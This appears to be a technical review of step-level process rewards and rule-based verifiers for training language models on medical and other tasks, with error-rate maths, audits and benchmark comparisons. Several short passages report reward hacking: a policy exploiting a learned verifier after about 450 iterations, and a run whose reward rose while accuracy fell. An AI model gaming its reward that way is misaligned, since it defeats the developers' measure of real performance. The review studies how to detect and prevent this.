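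A program may reject a valid answer over formatting alone, because the model wrote "Non-random" where the list has "non_random", or because it added an explanation on the same line. Pronesti and colleagues' prompt names one step "Baseline_imbalance", but their worked example stores it as "Baseline_Imbalance". If the program were case-sensitive, it would reject that step name in every trace that followed the prompt. Two of the general-purpose models they tested produced unparsable or inconclusive output on all three test sets.

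Borderline cases also cause mismatches. If 1% of outcomes are missing, a model may write *low* where the reference has *none*, and the program scores this the same as *high*. A mismatch may also occur because the model followed another valid path through the procedure.

False acceptances are more common when the list of possible labels is short, because a model that guesses between two labels will match the reference half the time. A wrong reference makes the program reject the right answer. With only two labels, it also makes the program accept the only wrong answer, whereas in mathematics few models will happen to give the same wrong answer as the reference.

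### What errors do to training

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a label it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Let *a* be its false-rejection rate and *b* its false-acceptance rate. A correct label earns 1 − *a* on average, and a wrong label earns *b*. The gap between them is therefore:

*gap = (1 − a) − b = 1 − a − b*

A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. If a step has two possible labels and a share *e* of the references is wrong, *a* and *b* both equal *e*, so the gap is 1 − 2*e*. The next table applies the formula to the estimates above, under the assumption that the model is right half the time on the science answers.

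| Verifier | *a* | *b* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, 3.3% of references wrong | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
| Two labels, 11.5% of references wrong | 11.5% | 11.5% | 0.77 |
| Hugging Face verifier, science answers | 53% | 1% | 0.46 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

As long as the gap is positive, correct labels earn more reward on average, which helps explain why training can work with a poor verifier. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on the science questions with the Hugging Face verifier, which rejects about half of the correct answers. The model's score on a separate science test still rose from 36.4% to 41.4%. When a second, learned verifier rechecked the answers the rules had rejected, the score reached 45.0%.

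However, the average gap can hide serious errors, because GRPO compares traces written for the same question, which are all checked against the same reference label. If three of four traces have the right label and all four give the same final answer, a wrong reference label reverses the signs of the advantages. Each correct trace then gets −0.58 and the mistaken one gets 1.73, so training strongly reinforces the mistaken trace.

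If such errors are scattered at random, correct labels on similar trials outweigh them. Suppose 1,000 trials include 40 that assigned patients by date or surname, and the assignment method is mislabeled in 33 of the 1,000. Scattered errors would affect only one or two of the 40, so the model would still learn that these methods are *non-random*. But if all 33 errors fell among the 40, *a* and *b* would both be 82.5% for this kind of trial, and the gap would be −0.65. The model would learn to call assignment by date random, even though the average gap over all 1,000 trials is still 0.93.

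Silver labels are prone to this kind of systematic error because one model writes them all and repeats its mistakes. A mistaken rule causes systematic error too. The harm also depends on what the model being trained learns from the error. If a verifier always rejects angles in degrees, the model mainly learns to use radians, but if a verifier accepts assignment by date, the model learns something false about trials.

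Yuan and colleagues analyse verifier errors mathematically in an appendix. They consider a simplified form of training in which the verifier gives 1 or 0 and each action pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Let *ε* be the share of the model's actions on which the verifier disagrees with a perfect one, and let *G* be the largest push that any action can give. They prove that:

*error in the average update ≤ G × ε*

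Where the verifiers agree, they produce the same push, so the difference is zero. Where they disagree, the difference is one push, which is at most *G*. The average difference over all actions is therefore at most *Gε*.

The error comes close to this limit when the mistaken rewards all push the update the same way, as they would if the verifier always accepted assignment by date. Errors unrelated to the content of the action instead replace the true reward, on average, with *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *true reward*. Adding the constant *b* to every action's reward has no effect on the average update, so the average update still points in the right direction but is 1 − *a* − *b* times its proper size. Random errors therefore slow learning without redirecting it, as systematic errors can.

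This analysis leaves out GRPO's normalisation and several other parts of real training, so it cannot predict a model's final performance. Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped scores in a Sokoban experiment. Swapping 20% leaves a gap of 0.6 and swapping 40% leaves 0.2, but the difference in results was well within the variation between test runs. The researchers did not test systematic errors, which should do more harm at the same rate.

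The choice of verifier can greatly affect training when answers are hard to compare. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on their mathematics and physics problems and averaged its scores on several benchmarks. The average was 13.3% before training, 16.3% after training with math-verify, and 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. It fell to 9.5% with a smaller model trained as a verifier, even though that verifier had agreed with people on 83% of the disputed cases in Principia VerifyBench. On an older dataset with mostly numerical answers, the three verifiers gave similar results, from 28.7% to 30.5%.

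### Auditing a verifier

A developer can find many of these problems by auditing the check before training begins. The audit should test the program, the reference labels and the match between them separately, because each needs a different fix.

1. **Test the program on known inputs.** For randomisation, this means running all 16 combinations of labels through the decision rule and comparing the results with the written procedure. The developer should also enter correct labels with different capitals, hyphens and punctuation, as well as empty answers and answers that contain both labels.
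2. **Collect independent labels.** Two experts should agree on written instructions, practise on a few trials, and then label a sample without seeing the reviewers' rating, the reference label or each other's answers. Their disagreements show which steps lack a clear correct label.
3. **Score traces from the model that will be trained.** In Yuan and colleagues' bound, *ε* depends on what that model writes. A verifier may do well on tidy traces from a large model and badly on those from a small one.
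4. **Calculate *a* and *b* for each step and each label.** Non-random trials may be so rare that a simple random sample contains almost none, so the sample should include extra ones.
5. **Read the errors and look for a pattern.** Ten errors spread over all domains are less worrying than ten trials with the same method and the same wrong label.

The sample has to be larger than 20 traces. If experts find no errors among *n* independently sampled labels, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Sixty labels with no errors rule out only error rates above 5%, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above 1%. The same calculation applies to each domain or label for which the developer wants a separate guarantee.

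If experts cannot agree on a step even with written instructions, leaving it out of the reward is probably better than giving it a small weight, because GRPO's normalisation can magnify that weight.

The error rates can also change during training, because the model begins to write different traces and may learn to exploit the check. Huang and colleagues monitored this by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and comparing the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgement. The rule-based verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement throughout. When they used a learned verifier that they had trained to recheck rejected answers, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 iterations but GPT-4o's scores did not. This happened even though the learned verifier had been more accurate than its untrained version in tests before the model's training began.

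## Does rewarding checked steps train better models?

In the published experiments, adding a reward for checked steps to an outcome reward usually raises accuracy by a few percentage points. Step rewards alone help much less, except in tasks where a correct step is itself progress towards the goal.

### The risk-of-bias experiment

Pronesti and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model receives the full text of a trial's papers, a comparison such as stem cells against placebo, an outcome such as remission, and the definition of one type of bias. It works through the steps for that type and then rates the risk as low, moderate or high. The researchers used GRPO to train one copy on an outcome reward alone and another on that reward plus the step scores.

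They tested both copies against human reviewers' ratings in three test sets. The same research group built one of these, CochraneForest, from Cochrane reviews. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) assembled the other two for the RoBBR benchmark, described in *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports*. One has ratings from Cochrane reviews and the other from reviews published elsewhere.

Accuracy is the share of examples in which the model gives the reviewers' rating. A model can achieve high accuracy by favouring the most common rating, so the researchers also report macro-F1. The F1 score for each rating combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating with the share of examples with that rating that it found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. The table gives accuracy first and macro-F1 second, both in percent.

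| Test set | Examples | Outcome reward | Outcome and step rewards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 1,846 | 81.5 / 70.2 | 87.9 / 76.7 | 6.4 / 6.5 |
| RoBBR, Cochrane | 906 | 63.1 / 58.0 | 65.2 / 58.5 | 2.1 / 0.5 |
| RoBBR, non-Cochrane | 2,489 | 56.8 / 45.1 | 60.7 / 47.2 | 3.9 / 2.1 |

Both measures rose on all three sets, but the gains varied a lot. The 6.5% advantage over outcome rewards in the paper's abstract is the macro-F1 gain on the most favourable set. Pronesti and colleagues kept that figure in the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026.

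On the Cochrane half of RoBBR, the gain in accuracy amounts to about 19 more correct answers. If the examples were independent and the two copies' errors were unrelated, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy gains would be about 2.3 points on CochraneForest, 4.4 on the Cochrane half of RoBBR and 2.7 on the other half. The real margins could be wider, because many examples come from the same trial, or narrower, because both copies answered the same questions. These estimates also exclude chance differences between training runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

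On RoBBR, a model that always answered "low" would be right on 62.0% of the Cochrane examples and 58.9% of the others, based on the label counts that Wang and colleagues give. Models trained with both rewards beat that baseline by 3.2 points on the Cochrane examples and 1.8 points on the others. Models trained with the outcome reward alone beat it by 1.1 points on the Cochrane examples but fall 2.1 points short on the others. The trained models are more useful than these margins suggest, because always answering "low" would give a macro-F1 of only about 25% on either set, but their ratings are still wrong in more than a third of cases.

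### Why was the gain largest on CochraneForest?

CochraneForest resembles the training data most closely. Pronesti, Bettencourt-Silva and colleagues built it in *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies* (2025) from Cochrane reviews whose included trials were all freely available. They kept only reviews where at least two trials in the same analysis reached different conclusions, which left 48 reviews and 263 trials.

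Most of the training examples come from CochraneForestExt, a larger dataset that Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning*) built in much the same way. They dropped the requirement for differing conclusions and included 104 reviews. To prevent leakage, they removed every study that appears in CochraneForest.

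However, they excluded individual studies rather than whole reviews, so one review could have supplied trials to both datasets. The same reviewers would then have rated both training and test trials, and a model could learn their habits without getting better at reading trials. Neither paper reports how many reviews the datasets share. The risk-of-bias study also took 774 training examples from RoBBR and doesn't report checking them against the test trials in CochraneForest.

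Shared reviews would also help a model trained on the outcome reward, so they could explain why both copies do so much better on CochraneForest than on RoBBR. They would explain the larger gain only if the step scores make a team's habits easier to learn, which is plausible because Llama wrote the reference labels to justify the reviewers' ratings.

RoBBR also fits the encoded steps less well. Wang and colleagues included reviews that used Cochrane's older tool and reviews that used RoB 2, and some reviews redefine the types of bias they assess. Across the two test sets, 331 examples concern deviations from the intended treatment, a domain that exists only in RoB 2. Pronesti, Belz and Hou don't have this domain, but they count all 3,395 RoBBR examples under their first six domains, so the model must have assessed those 331 with steps written for another kind of bias.

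The non-Cochrane examples come from 496 reviews that each contributed one paper, so a model can hardly succeed on them by learning the habits of a few teams. Pronesti and colleagues take the improvement on these examples as evidence that the method works beyond its training data. That is reasonable, but the evidence supports a gain of two to four points rather than the six on CochraneForest.

### Which part of the reward did the work?

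The researchers also trained models with parts of the reward removed. One version of the reward scored only whether the model took the right steps in the right order, and ignored the labels. The table shows accuracy on CochraneForest.

| Step reward | Without outcome reward | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% (untrained model) | 81.5% |
| Order of steps | 34.4% | 83.1% |
| Order of steps and labels | 40.2% | 87.9% |

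The untrained model does no better than random guessing among the three ratings. The outcome reward alone adds 48.6 points. The full step reward adds another 6.4 points, 1.6 from the order of the steps and 4.8 from the labels. Order probably contributes little because the model can copy it from the prompt.

The result of 40.2% without an outcome reward is surprisingly low, because a model that had learned to label every step correctly would have almost everything it needs to give the right rating. Perhaps the model didn't learn the labels well, or perhaps it did but never learned to turn them into a rating, because nothing in its reward depended on the rating. Applying the decision rule to the model's labels would distinguish these possibilities. If the resulting ratings were mostly right, the model had learned the labels.

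The researchers do not report this test, or how accurate the step labels were on unseen trials for any of the trained models. A process reward is supposed to produce more accurate steps, but the experiment gives direct evidence only of better final ratings.

The training curves reported by Pronesti and colleagues are only indirect evidence that better steps improve final answers. The scores for steps and answers rose together, and the researchers conclude that better steps directly improved the answers. But the training rewarded both at once, so the scores could have risen together even if the model had learned each separately.

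### Are fixed rules better than learned judges?

Pronesti and colleagues also trained models with step scores from two learned judges. One was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI that they prompted to grade each step. The other was Med-PRM, a process reward model for general medical reasoning.

Med-PRM also draws on guidelines, but it retrieves passages from them and from medical literature instead of turning them into rules. A neural network reads the passages relevant to a question alongside the reasoning and scores each step. If a trial assigned patients by the day of the week, for example, the network could apply a retrieved passage about assignment by date, even if no programmer had listed that method. Med-PRM could also retrieve an irrelevant passage or misread a relevant one, and its score would not show which had happened. It was designed for medical questions in general, so risk of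 bias is an unfamiliar task for it.

All the models in the next table received the same outcome reward, according to the paper. The results are for CochraneForest.

| Source of step scores | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 78.2% | 56.1% |
| Med-PRM | 76.8% | 53.4% |
| Rule-based verifier | 87.9% | 76.7% |

According to the paper's text, the learned judges "substantially improve over outcome-only training", but in these figures accuracy was three to five points lower with either judge than with outcome-only training, and macro-F1 was 14 to 17 points lower. Either the sentence is wrong, or the paper misdescribes the training behind a row of the table. The rule-based verifier performs best in both cases, but it is unclear whether the judges helped or did harm.

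The comparison also mixes the effect of fixed rules with the effect of reference labels. The rule-based verifier uses both, and the paper does not describe giving the labels to the judges. Without them, a judge has to work out whether a method was random, while the program only has to compare two words. The researchers could have isolated the effect of fixed rules by giving GPT-OSS the same labels. It would probably have graded most steps the same way as the program, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the labels.

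Learned judges have had mixed results elsewhere. A judge's score lowered average accuracy in the MedGuideX experiment, but step rewards from a model that could see the reference solutions helped Yuan and colleagues' customer service agents. In mathematics, Agrawal and colleagues used learned step scores only when every answer in a group was wrong, and got better results than with outcome rewards alone. This limits the harm from a bad judge, because its scores can't give a wrong answer more reward than a correct one in the same group.

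Wang (2026) tests verifiers before using them in training. The test, a benchmark called *PRIME*, measures how well verifiers assess solutions in mathematics and engineering when they have to consider the derivation as well as the answer. When Qwen3-14B-Base was trained with verifiers that did well on PRIME, its scores on three sets of competition problems were 7 to 9 points higher than with outcome-only verification. A verifier's accuracy on the benchmark also predicted how well training with it would work, with a straight line accounting for more than 92% of the variation (R² > 0.92). If this holds in medicine, a judge's measured accuracy on risk-of-bias steps would be a better guide to its value for training than whether it is a program or a neural network.

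### Did the reasoning become more coherent?

Pronesti and colleagues report coherence, the agreement between a model's rating and its own labels, and "coherent accuracy", which their formula defines as the share of all examples that are both coherent and correct. The last column below is coherent accuracy divided by coherence, which gives the share of coherent answers that were correct.

| Model | Coherent | Coherent and correct | Correct among coherent |
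|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 36.2% | 28.5% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 44.3% | 24.9% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 50.7% | 27.1% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both rewards, GRPO | 89.5% | 75.0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both rewards, DAPO | 80.1% | 69.4% | 87% |

The coherence figures for the GRPO model conflict with its accuracy of 87.9% on the same test set. They put 75.0% of its answers as coherent and correct, and 10.5% as incoherent. Even if every incoherent answer was correct, its accuracy would be only 85.5%.

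The paper's text instead describes coherent accuracy as accuracy among the coherent answers only, which makes the conflict worse. Answers that are both coherent and correct would then make up 67.1% of the total (75.0% of 89.5%), and overall accuracy could be at most 77.6%. The researchers may have calculated coherence on a different run or on part of the test set, but they don't say so. The increase in coherence is much too large for this discrepancy to account for, but the exact figures are unreliable.

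The two definitions also lead to different conclusions about the prompted models. Pronesti and colleagues write that these models rarely reach correct ratings even when their reasoning is consistent. But under the formula, 79% of GPT-OSS-120B's coherent answers were correct, not far below the trained model's 84%, so its main shortcoming was a lack of coherence.

Part of that gap may come from the prompt, which lists the steps and the permitted labels but not the decision rule. A prompted model therefore has to guess the rule and may follow RoB 2 instead, whereas the trained models could infer it from thousands of examples. Adding the rule to the prompt would have been a simple way to measure how much of the gap came from knowing this particular encoding.

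More seriously, the experiment omits a coherence figure for the copy trained on the outcome reward alone, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from process rewards and how much from practice at the task. Kim and colleagues made this comparison in school mathematics and found that adding checks made the answer match the reasoning much more often. A similar effect is plausible for risk of bias, but this experiment didn't measure it.

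The abstract also claims substantial gains in "evidence grounding", meaning how well the trial report supports the reasoning. The reported accuracy, macro-F1 and coherence scores don't measure this, since a model can give the right label and make up the sentence that supports it. The step reward didn't measure it either, because it didn't score the written justifications.

RoBBR includes a task that could fill this gap. Wang and colleagues took the reasons Cochrane reviewers gave for their ratings and identified the sentences in each paper that support those reasons. A model has to find those sentences, and its score is the share of the reviewers' points that its selection covers. GPT-4o scored 47.5%, the best of the models they tested in 2024. Running this test before and after training with step rewards would show whether the model got better at finding evidence.

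In the earlier work on extracting numbers from trials, Pronesti and colleagues read 132 explanations by each of two models. The model trained by reinforcement learning got both the number and the reasoning right in 61% of cases, compared with 44% for the model trained to imitate worked solutions. It invented reasoning in 5 cases, compared with 20 for the other model. The risk-of-bias study has no comparable check of its trained models.

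### Fixed checks for agents that use tools

A later experiment avoids some of these problems because its checks don't need reference labels for the steps. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, trained agents on four kinds of task and wrote a program to check the intermediate work in each:

- **Questions that combine facts from several articles:** whether the evidence the agent cites appears in the source.
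- **Programming:** which version of the code each test applied to, and whether the test gives the same result when the program runs it again.
- **Mathematics with images:** whether the program can reproduce the part of the image that the agent cropped, and whether the final answer matches the text of the agent's earlier claim.
- **Mathematics in text:** whether the numerical equations in the reasoning are true.

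Each check returns a score between 0 and 1, and the weighted scores for a whole attempt add up to at most 1. The total reward is:

*reward = w × outcome score + (1 − w) × process score*

For the first 50 updates, *w* is 1, so training uses only the outcome. After that, the researchers draw *w* at random between 0 and 1 for each question and use the same value for every attempt at that question.

They compared these checks with a judge model, Qwen3.5-9B, that scored the same kinds of intermediate work. The next table shows accuracy for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students, and HotpotQA contains the questions that require combining information from several articles. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MATH-Vision contains mathematics problems with images.

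| Benchmark | No training | Outcome only | With judge | With fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 26.67% | 33.33% | 36.67% | 40.00% |
| AIME 2026 | 50.00% | 52.50% | 53.33% | 55.83% |
| HotpotQA | 46.78% | 57.73% | 58.28% | 60.18% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.47% | 47.96% | 48.72% | 49.57% |
| MATH-Vision | 30.13% | 33.22% | 35.20% | 34.54% |
| Average | 38.81% | 44.95% | 46.44% | 48.02% |

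The fixed checks beat outcome-only training on every benchmark, by 3.1 points on average. The same was true with the larger Qwen3.5-9B, which averaged 53.66% with the checks and 51.36% with outcome-only training. On HotpotQA, the gain was about 2.5 points with either GRPO or PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network.

The advantage over the judge is less certain. It averages 1.6 points, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the two AIME contests, which have only 30 problems each. On AIME 2025, the difference is one problem. The judge was small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might have done better. Unlike in the risk-of-bias study, though, adding the judge to the outcome reward gave better results than the outcome reward alone in every row.

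On MATH-Vision the judge came out ahead by 0.7 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that their visual checks missed what mattered. A program can confirm that an agent cropped the part of the image it claimed to crop, and that its answer repeats its earlier claim, without testing whether the agent understood the diagram. An agent that misreads an angle in the right crop and then repeats the mistake passes both checks. The difference is too small to establish this explanation, but the explanation fits the distinction between checking evidence and checking what the evidence means.

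### What do step rewards add to an outcome reward?

Xu and colleagues also tested process rewards without an outcome reward. They rewarded the agent for finding the facts that HotpotQA's human annotators had marked as necessary for each answer. This design matches the one Pronesti and colleagues used, so the results can be compared.

| Training reward | Risk of bias, CochraneForest | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
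| None | 32.9% | 46.78% |
| Process only | 40.2% | 47.27% |
| Outcome only | 81.5% | 57.73% |
| Both | 87.9% | 61.40% |

In both experiments, the outcome reward produced most of the improvement, and combining it with step rewards worked best. On HotpotQA, rewarding the right evidence added only half a point on its own but 3.7 points on top of the outcome reward. Finding the relevant articles doesn't help an agent much if it hasn't learned to answer from them. The fixed checks, which don't use the human annotations, scored 60.18% and achieved about two thirds of the gain from human-marked evidence.

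The main exception is the puzzle experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where step rewards alone beat the outcome reward. In Sokoban, a move that starts a shortest solution brings the player closer to winning, so a model that keeps earning the step reward solves the puzzle. By contrast, a model that gives a trial four correct labels still has to write the rating, and a model that finds a relevant article still has to read it. A developer whose checks cover only part of the task therefore needs the outcome reward for the rest.

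Partial credit can also help when it concerns the ingredients of an answer. In the number extraction task, a model reads figures such as deaths and group sizes from a trial, and a fixed formula calculates which treatment the trial favours. Pronesti and colleagues compared a reward for getting every number right with one that gives partial credit:

*reward = (1 + correct numbers) / (1 + all numbers)*

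When three of four numbers are right, the partial-credit reward is 0.8 and the all-or-nothing reward is zero. The model trained with partial credit reached the right conclusion in 81.6% of 725 cases, compared with 79.7% for the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward, a difference of about 14 cases.

The same experiment suggests why better steps may produce only small gains in final accuracy. The model trained with partial credit extracted every number correctly in only 42.2% of cases, about half as often as it reached the right conclusion. The researchers counted that 24% of its extraction errors changed the conclusion. If a trial reports 18 deaths and the model reads 19, the result usually favours the same treatment. Correcting that mistake would help someone reusing the number in another analysis, but it would not make the conclusions more accurate. Final accuracy can therefore understate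 what a model has learned from a process reward. Measuring the rest requires reference labels for the steps in the test set, preferably from people.

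## What if several paths through the procedure are valid?

The risk-of-bias procedure fixes the order of its questions, and each trial has one reference label per step, so a program can compare a trace with a single correct path. Many procedures allow more than one valid path. Two doctors may weigh symptoms, test results and risk factors in different orders, or follow different guidelines, and still choose the same treatment for good reasons. A verifier that stores only one of their paths will penalise the other.

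In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) call this problem path multiplicity, where several valid paths can support one answer. They also describe a path–answer gap, where a valid path may not settle the answer.

### Two guidelines for chest pain

Their example is the question of when doctors should use high-sensitivity troponin tests. Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin into the blood, and these tests detect very small amounts of it. One path comes from NICE's *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), a guideline for England's health service with later amendments. It runs as follows:

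1. If doctors do not suspect an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack), they should not use the test.
2. If they do, they estimate the risk of a heart attack with a validated tool.
3. At high or moderate risk, they perform the tests. At low risk, they repeat the test if the first is positive, and a single negative test may be enough to rule out one type of heart attack.

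The other path comes from a Brazilian Society of Cardiology guideline, summarised in *SBC Guidelines on Unstable Angina and Non-ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Feitosa-Filho, Baracioli and colleagues, 2015). Doctors classify the probability of the syndrome, then the patient's risk of major cardiac events and of bleeding. They measure markers of heart damage on admission and, if the first result is normal or mildly raised, again six to nine hours later.

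Bhatt and Zitnik treat the two paths as support for the same answer, but the guidelines only partly agree. NICE tells doctors to perform high-sensitivity troponin tests on anyone at high or moderate risk. The Brazilian guideline recommends troponin tests in general but lists the high-sensitivity test only as something doctors can consider, alongside another marker, for patients who arrive within six hours of their first symptoms. Anyone who wants a verifier to accept both paths has to read both guidelines closely enough to notice such differences.

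A cancer case from the same paper shows the path–answer gap more clearly. A 72-year-old woman has small-cell lung cancer that has progressed after two lines of chemotherapy, and she is now very ill. The model writes a path with two steps, relapse after treatment and poor performance status (a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life). The correct option is palliative care with possible single-drug chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Another option offers palliative care alone, and a third adds targeted drugs to the possible treatments. The same two steps could lead to any of these options, so checking the path does not show which one is correct.

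### How GUIDER scores a path

Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER, trains one language model in two roles with different prompts. As the controller, the model proposes likely paths for a patient. As the policy, it writes its own path and an answer without seeing those proposals. Each training case comes with one reference path from a guideline, which the controller learns to imitate. The policy learns through GRPO, with a reward that a program calculates in six steps:

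1. The controller writes four candidate paths.
2. Each candidate gets a score, the share of the reference path's steps that it contains.
3. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: *weight = exp(score / 0.2) / sum of exp(score / 0.2) over all candidates*
4. It removes common words and words of one or two letters, then compares the policy's path with each candidate: *overlap = words in both paths / words in either path*
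5. It combines the candidates: *process reward = sum of weight × score × overlap*
6. It pays for the path only if the answer is right: *reward = answer reward × (1 + 0.2 × process reward)*

The answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Bhatt and Zitnik also multiply each score by a constant, but they do not report its value. The example below sets the constant to 1 and uses two candidates instead of four.

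Suppose the reference path for the lung cancer patient is "relapse after chemotherapy; poor performance status". Candidate A contains both steps and scores 1. Candidate B, "relapse after chemotherapy; new liver metastases", contains only the first and scores 0.5. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(2.5) is about 12.2, their weights are 0.924 and 0.076. If the policy writes the same path as candidate A, its overlap is 1 with A and 2/8 with B. Its process reward is then 0.924 × 1 × 1 + 0.076 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.93.

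| Policy's path | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | Process reward | Reward if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse after chemotherapy; poor performance status | 1 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| Relapse after chemotherapy; new liver metastases | 0.25 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Cancer returned following treatment; patient mostly confined to bed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The path in the last row means much the same as the path in the first row, but they share no counted words. GRPO can turn this small difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. If the policy writes four correct answers, one with the first path, one with the second and two with the last, the advantages are 1.66, −0.08, −0.79 and −0.79. Training then discourages two sound traces because of their wording.

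Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent wording. It can also miss a contradiction, because the program drops two-letter words and so gives "contraindication to chemotherapy" and "no contraindication to chemotherapy" an overlap of 1. Word overlap also ignores the order of the steps. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that instead compares vectors representing the meaning of the text. This allows for different wording, but the scoring then relies on a neural network, and two sentences that differ by a "no" may still have similar vectors.

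The candidates also allow only limited variety. A candidate that shares no step with the reference path scores 0 and adds nothing to the reward, even if it follows another guideline correctly. If the reference for a chest-pain case came from NICE, a path from a Brazilian guideline would count only for the steps that the two guidelines share.

GUIDER is therefore only partly rule-based. Its arithmetic is fixed, but the model being trained generates the paths used for comparison. The controller's errors enter the reward, and because both roles use the same parameters, the same mistake may appear in both paths and count as agreement. The reference path limits this problem because it determines how much weight each candidate gets.

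### What did GUIDER achieve?

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B on questions mainly from *MedGUIDE*, a benchmark separate from MedGuideX. MedGUIDE's multiple-choice questions are based on 55 decision trees for 17 types of cancer, with patient cases written by language models. The table gives weighted accuracy and adherence on questions kept out of training. For adherence, GPT-5.4 graded each path from 0 to 5 against the reference path, and the published figures appear to be rescaled to a 100-point scale.

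| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then GRPO with an answer reward | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and a single path | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then GRPO with answer and path rewards | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Compared with fine-tuning on answers alone, imitating a single path made the model follow guidelines much more closely but lowered accuracy by 14 points. GUIDER did best on both accuracy and adherence. Its results varied little over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 points for accuracy and 0.5 for adherence.

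It is harder to tell which part of GUIDER was responsible. GUIDER started from the model fine-tuned on answers, which had an accuracy of 78.0, and gained 4.5 points. GRPO with path rewards gained a similar 4.2 points, but it started from the single-path model, which had an accuracy of 64.0. Almost all of the 14-point difference between their final accuracies therefore existed before reinforcement learning. GUIDER's adherence may also come more from the controller's imitation of reference paths than from the process reward, because both roles share parameters. Training GUIDER with the process reward set to zero would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include this experiment.

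When the researchers increased the number of candidates from one to two, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 80.3 and adherence from 70.2 to 72.5. Results changed little beyond four candidates. Accuracy improved more than adherence, which would make sense if extra candidates let the reward recognise more valid paths. But a larger sample is also more likely to include a close match to the reference path, and that match then gets most of the weight, so extra candidates could help even if every case had only one valid path.

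The adherence score cannot settle this either, because the judge is instructed to check whether the path contains the reference path's key steps in an equivalent order. A model that took a different valid route would get a low grade, so the score has the same problem with multiple valid paths that GUIDER was designed to handle.

GUIDER also beat three other reinforcement learning methods for clinical reasoning, the best of which scored 79.2 for accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without this training, scored 70.0 for accuracy and 67.2 for adherence. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better on RealMedQA, where a judge compares answers with NICE recommendations. It scored 2.8 out of 5 and GUIDER scored 1.9, so much of what GUIDER learned seems specific to the cancer guidelines it trained on.

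### Paying for the path only when the answer is right

The last step of GUIDER's calculation is an answer gate, which cancels the process reward if the answer is wrong. Without a gate, a model can earn reward for plausible paths while its answers get worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a training run that added rewards for behaviour to the reward for a right answer. The total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The book argues that changing the weights of these rewards would only have moved the problem elsewhere, so its remedy is a gate.

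Bhatt and Zitnik did not test GUIDER without its gate, but Tu, Li and Wen (2026) tested the effect of removing a gate in mathematics in *H²R*. A judge model rated the reasoning in each solution from 1 to 5. A right answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the reasoning, and a wrong one earned nothing. The model trained with this reward solved 21 of 46 test problems, compared with 19 for a softer gate that left some reward for wrong answers and 18 for no gate.

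A difference of three problems is weak evidence, and the judge's ratings are more informative. Without the gate, the judge gave 34.2% of wrong solutions at least 3 out of 5 for their reasoning. The final part of each problem usually asked for a proof of a stated claim, so a model could copy the claim and surround it with invalid steps.

A gate does little to penalize right answers reached by invalid paths. In the GUIDER example, such an answer still earns at least 1 out of a possible 1.2. *StructReward* (2026) puts more weight on the path. A right answer in the right format earns 0.35 if none of its steps match the reference and at least 1.10 if all of them do, while a wrong answer earns nothing for its steps.

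The gate also removes the process reward where it could help most, in groups where every answer is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues did the reverse and used step scores only in such groups. As a compromise, *ARCHER* (2026) rewards agreement with a reference trace if the answer is right or if the model's tool use scores above a threshold. Another compromise, used in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), is to penalize only the parts of the reasoning that produced a wrong answer.

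Whether a gate is worth using depends on how closely the path determines the answer. In the cancer case, a correct path leaves three options open, so rewarding the path alone could favor a model that never learns to choose among them. In risk-of-bias assessment, the decision rule derives the answer from the labels. If a model gets all four labels right and the answer wrong, it has made one mistake, and a gate would discard the evidence that the labels were correct.

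### Counting deviations from a process model

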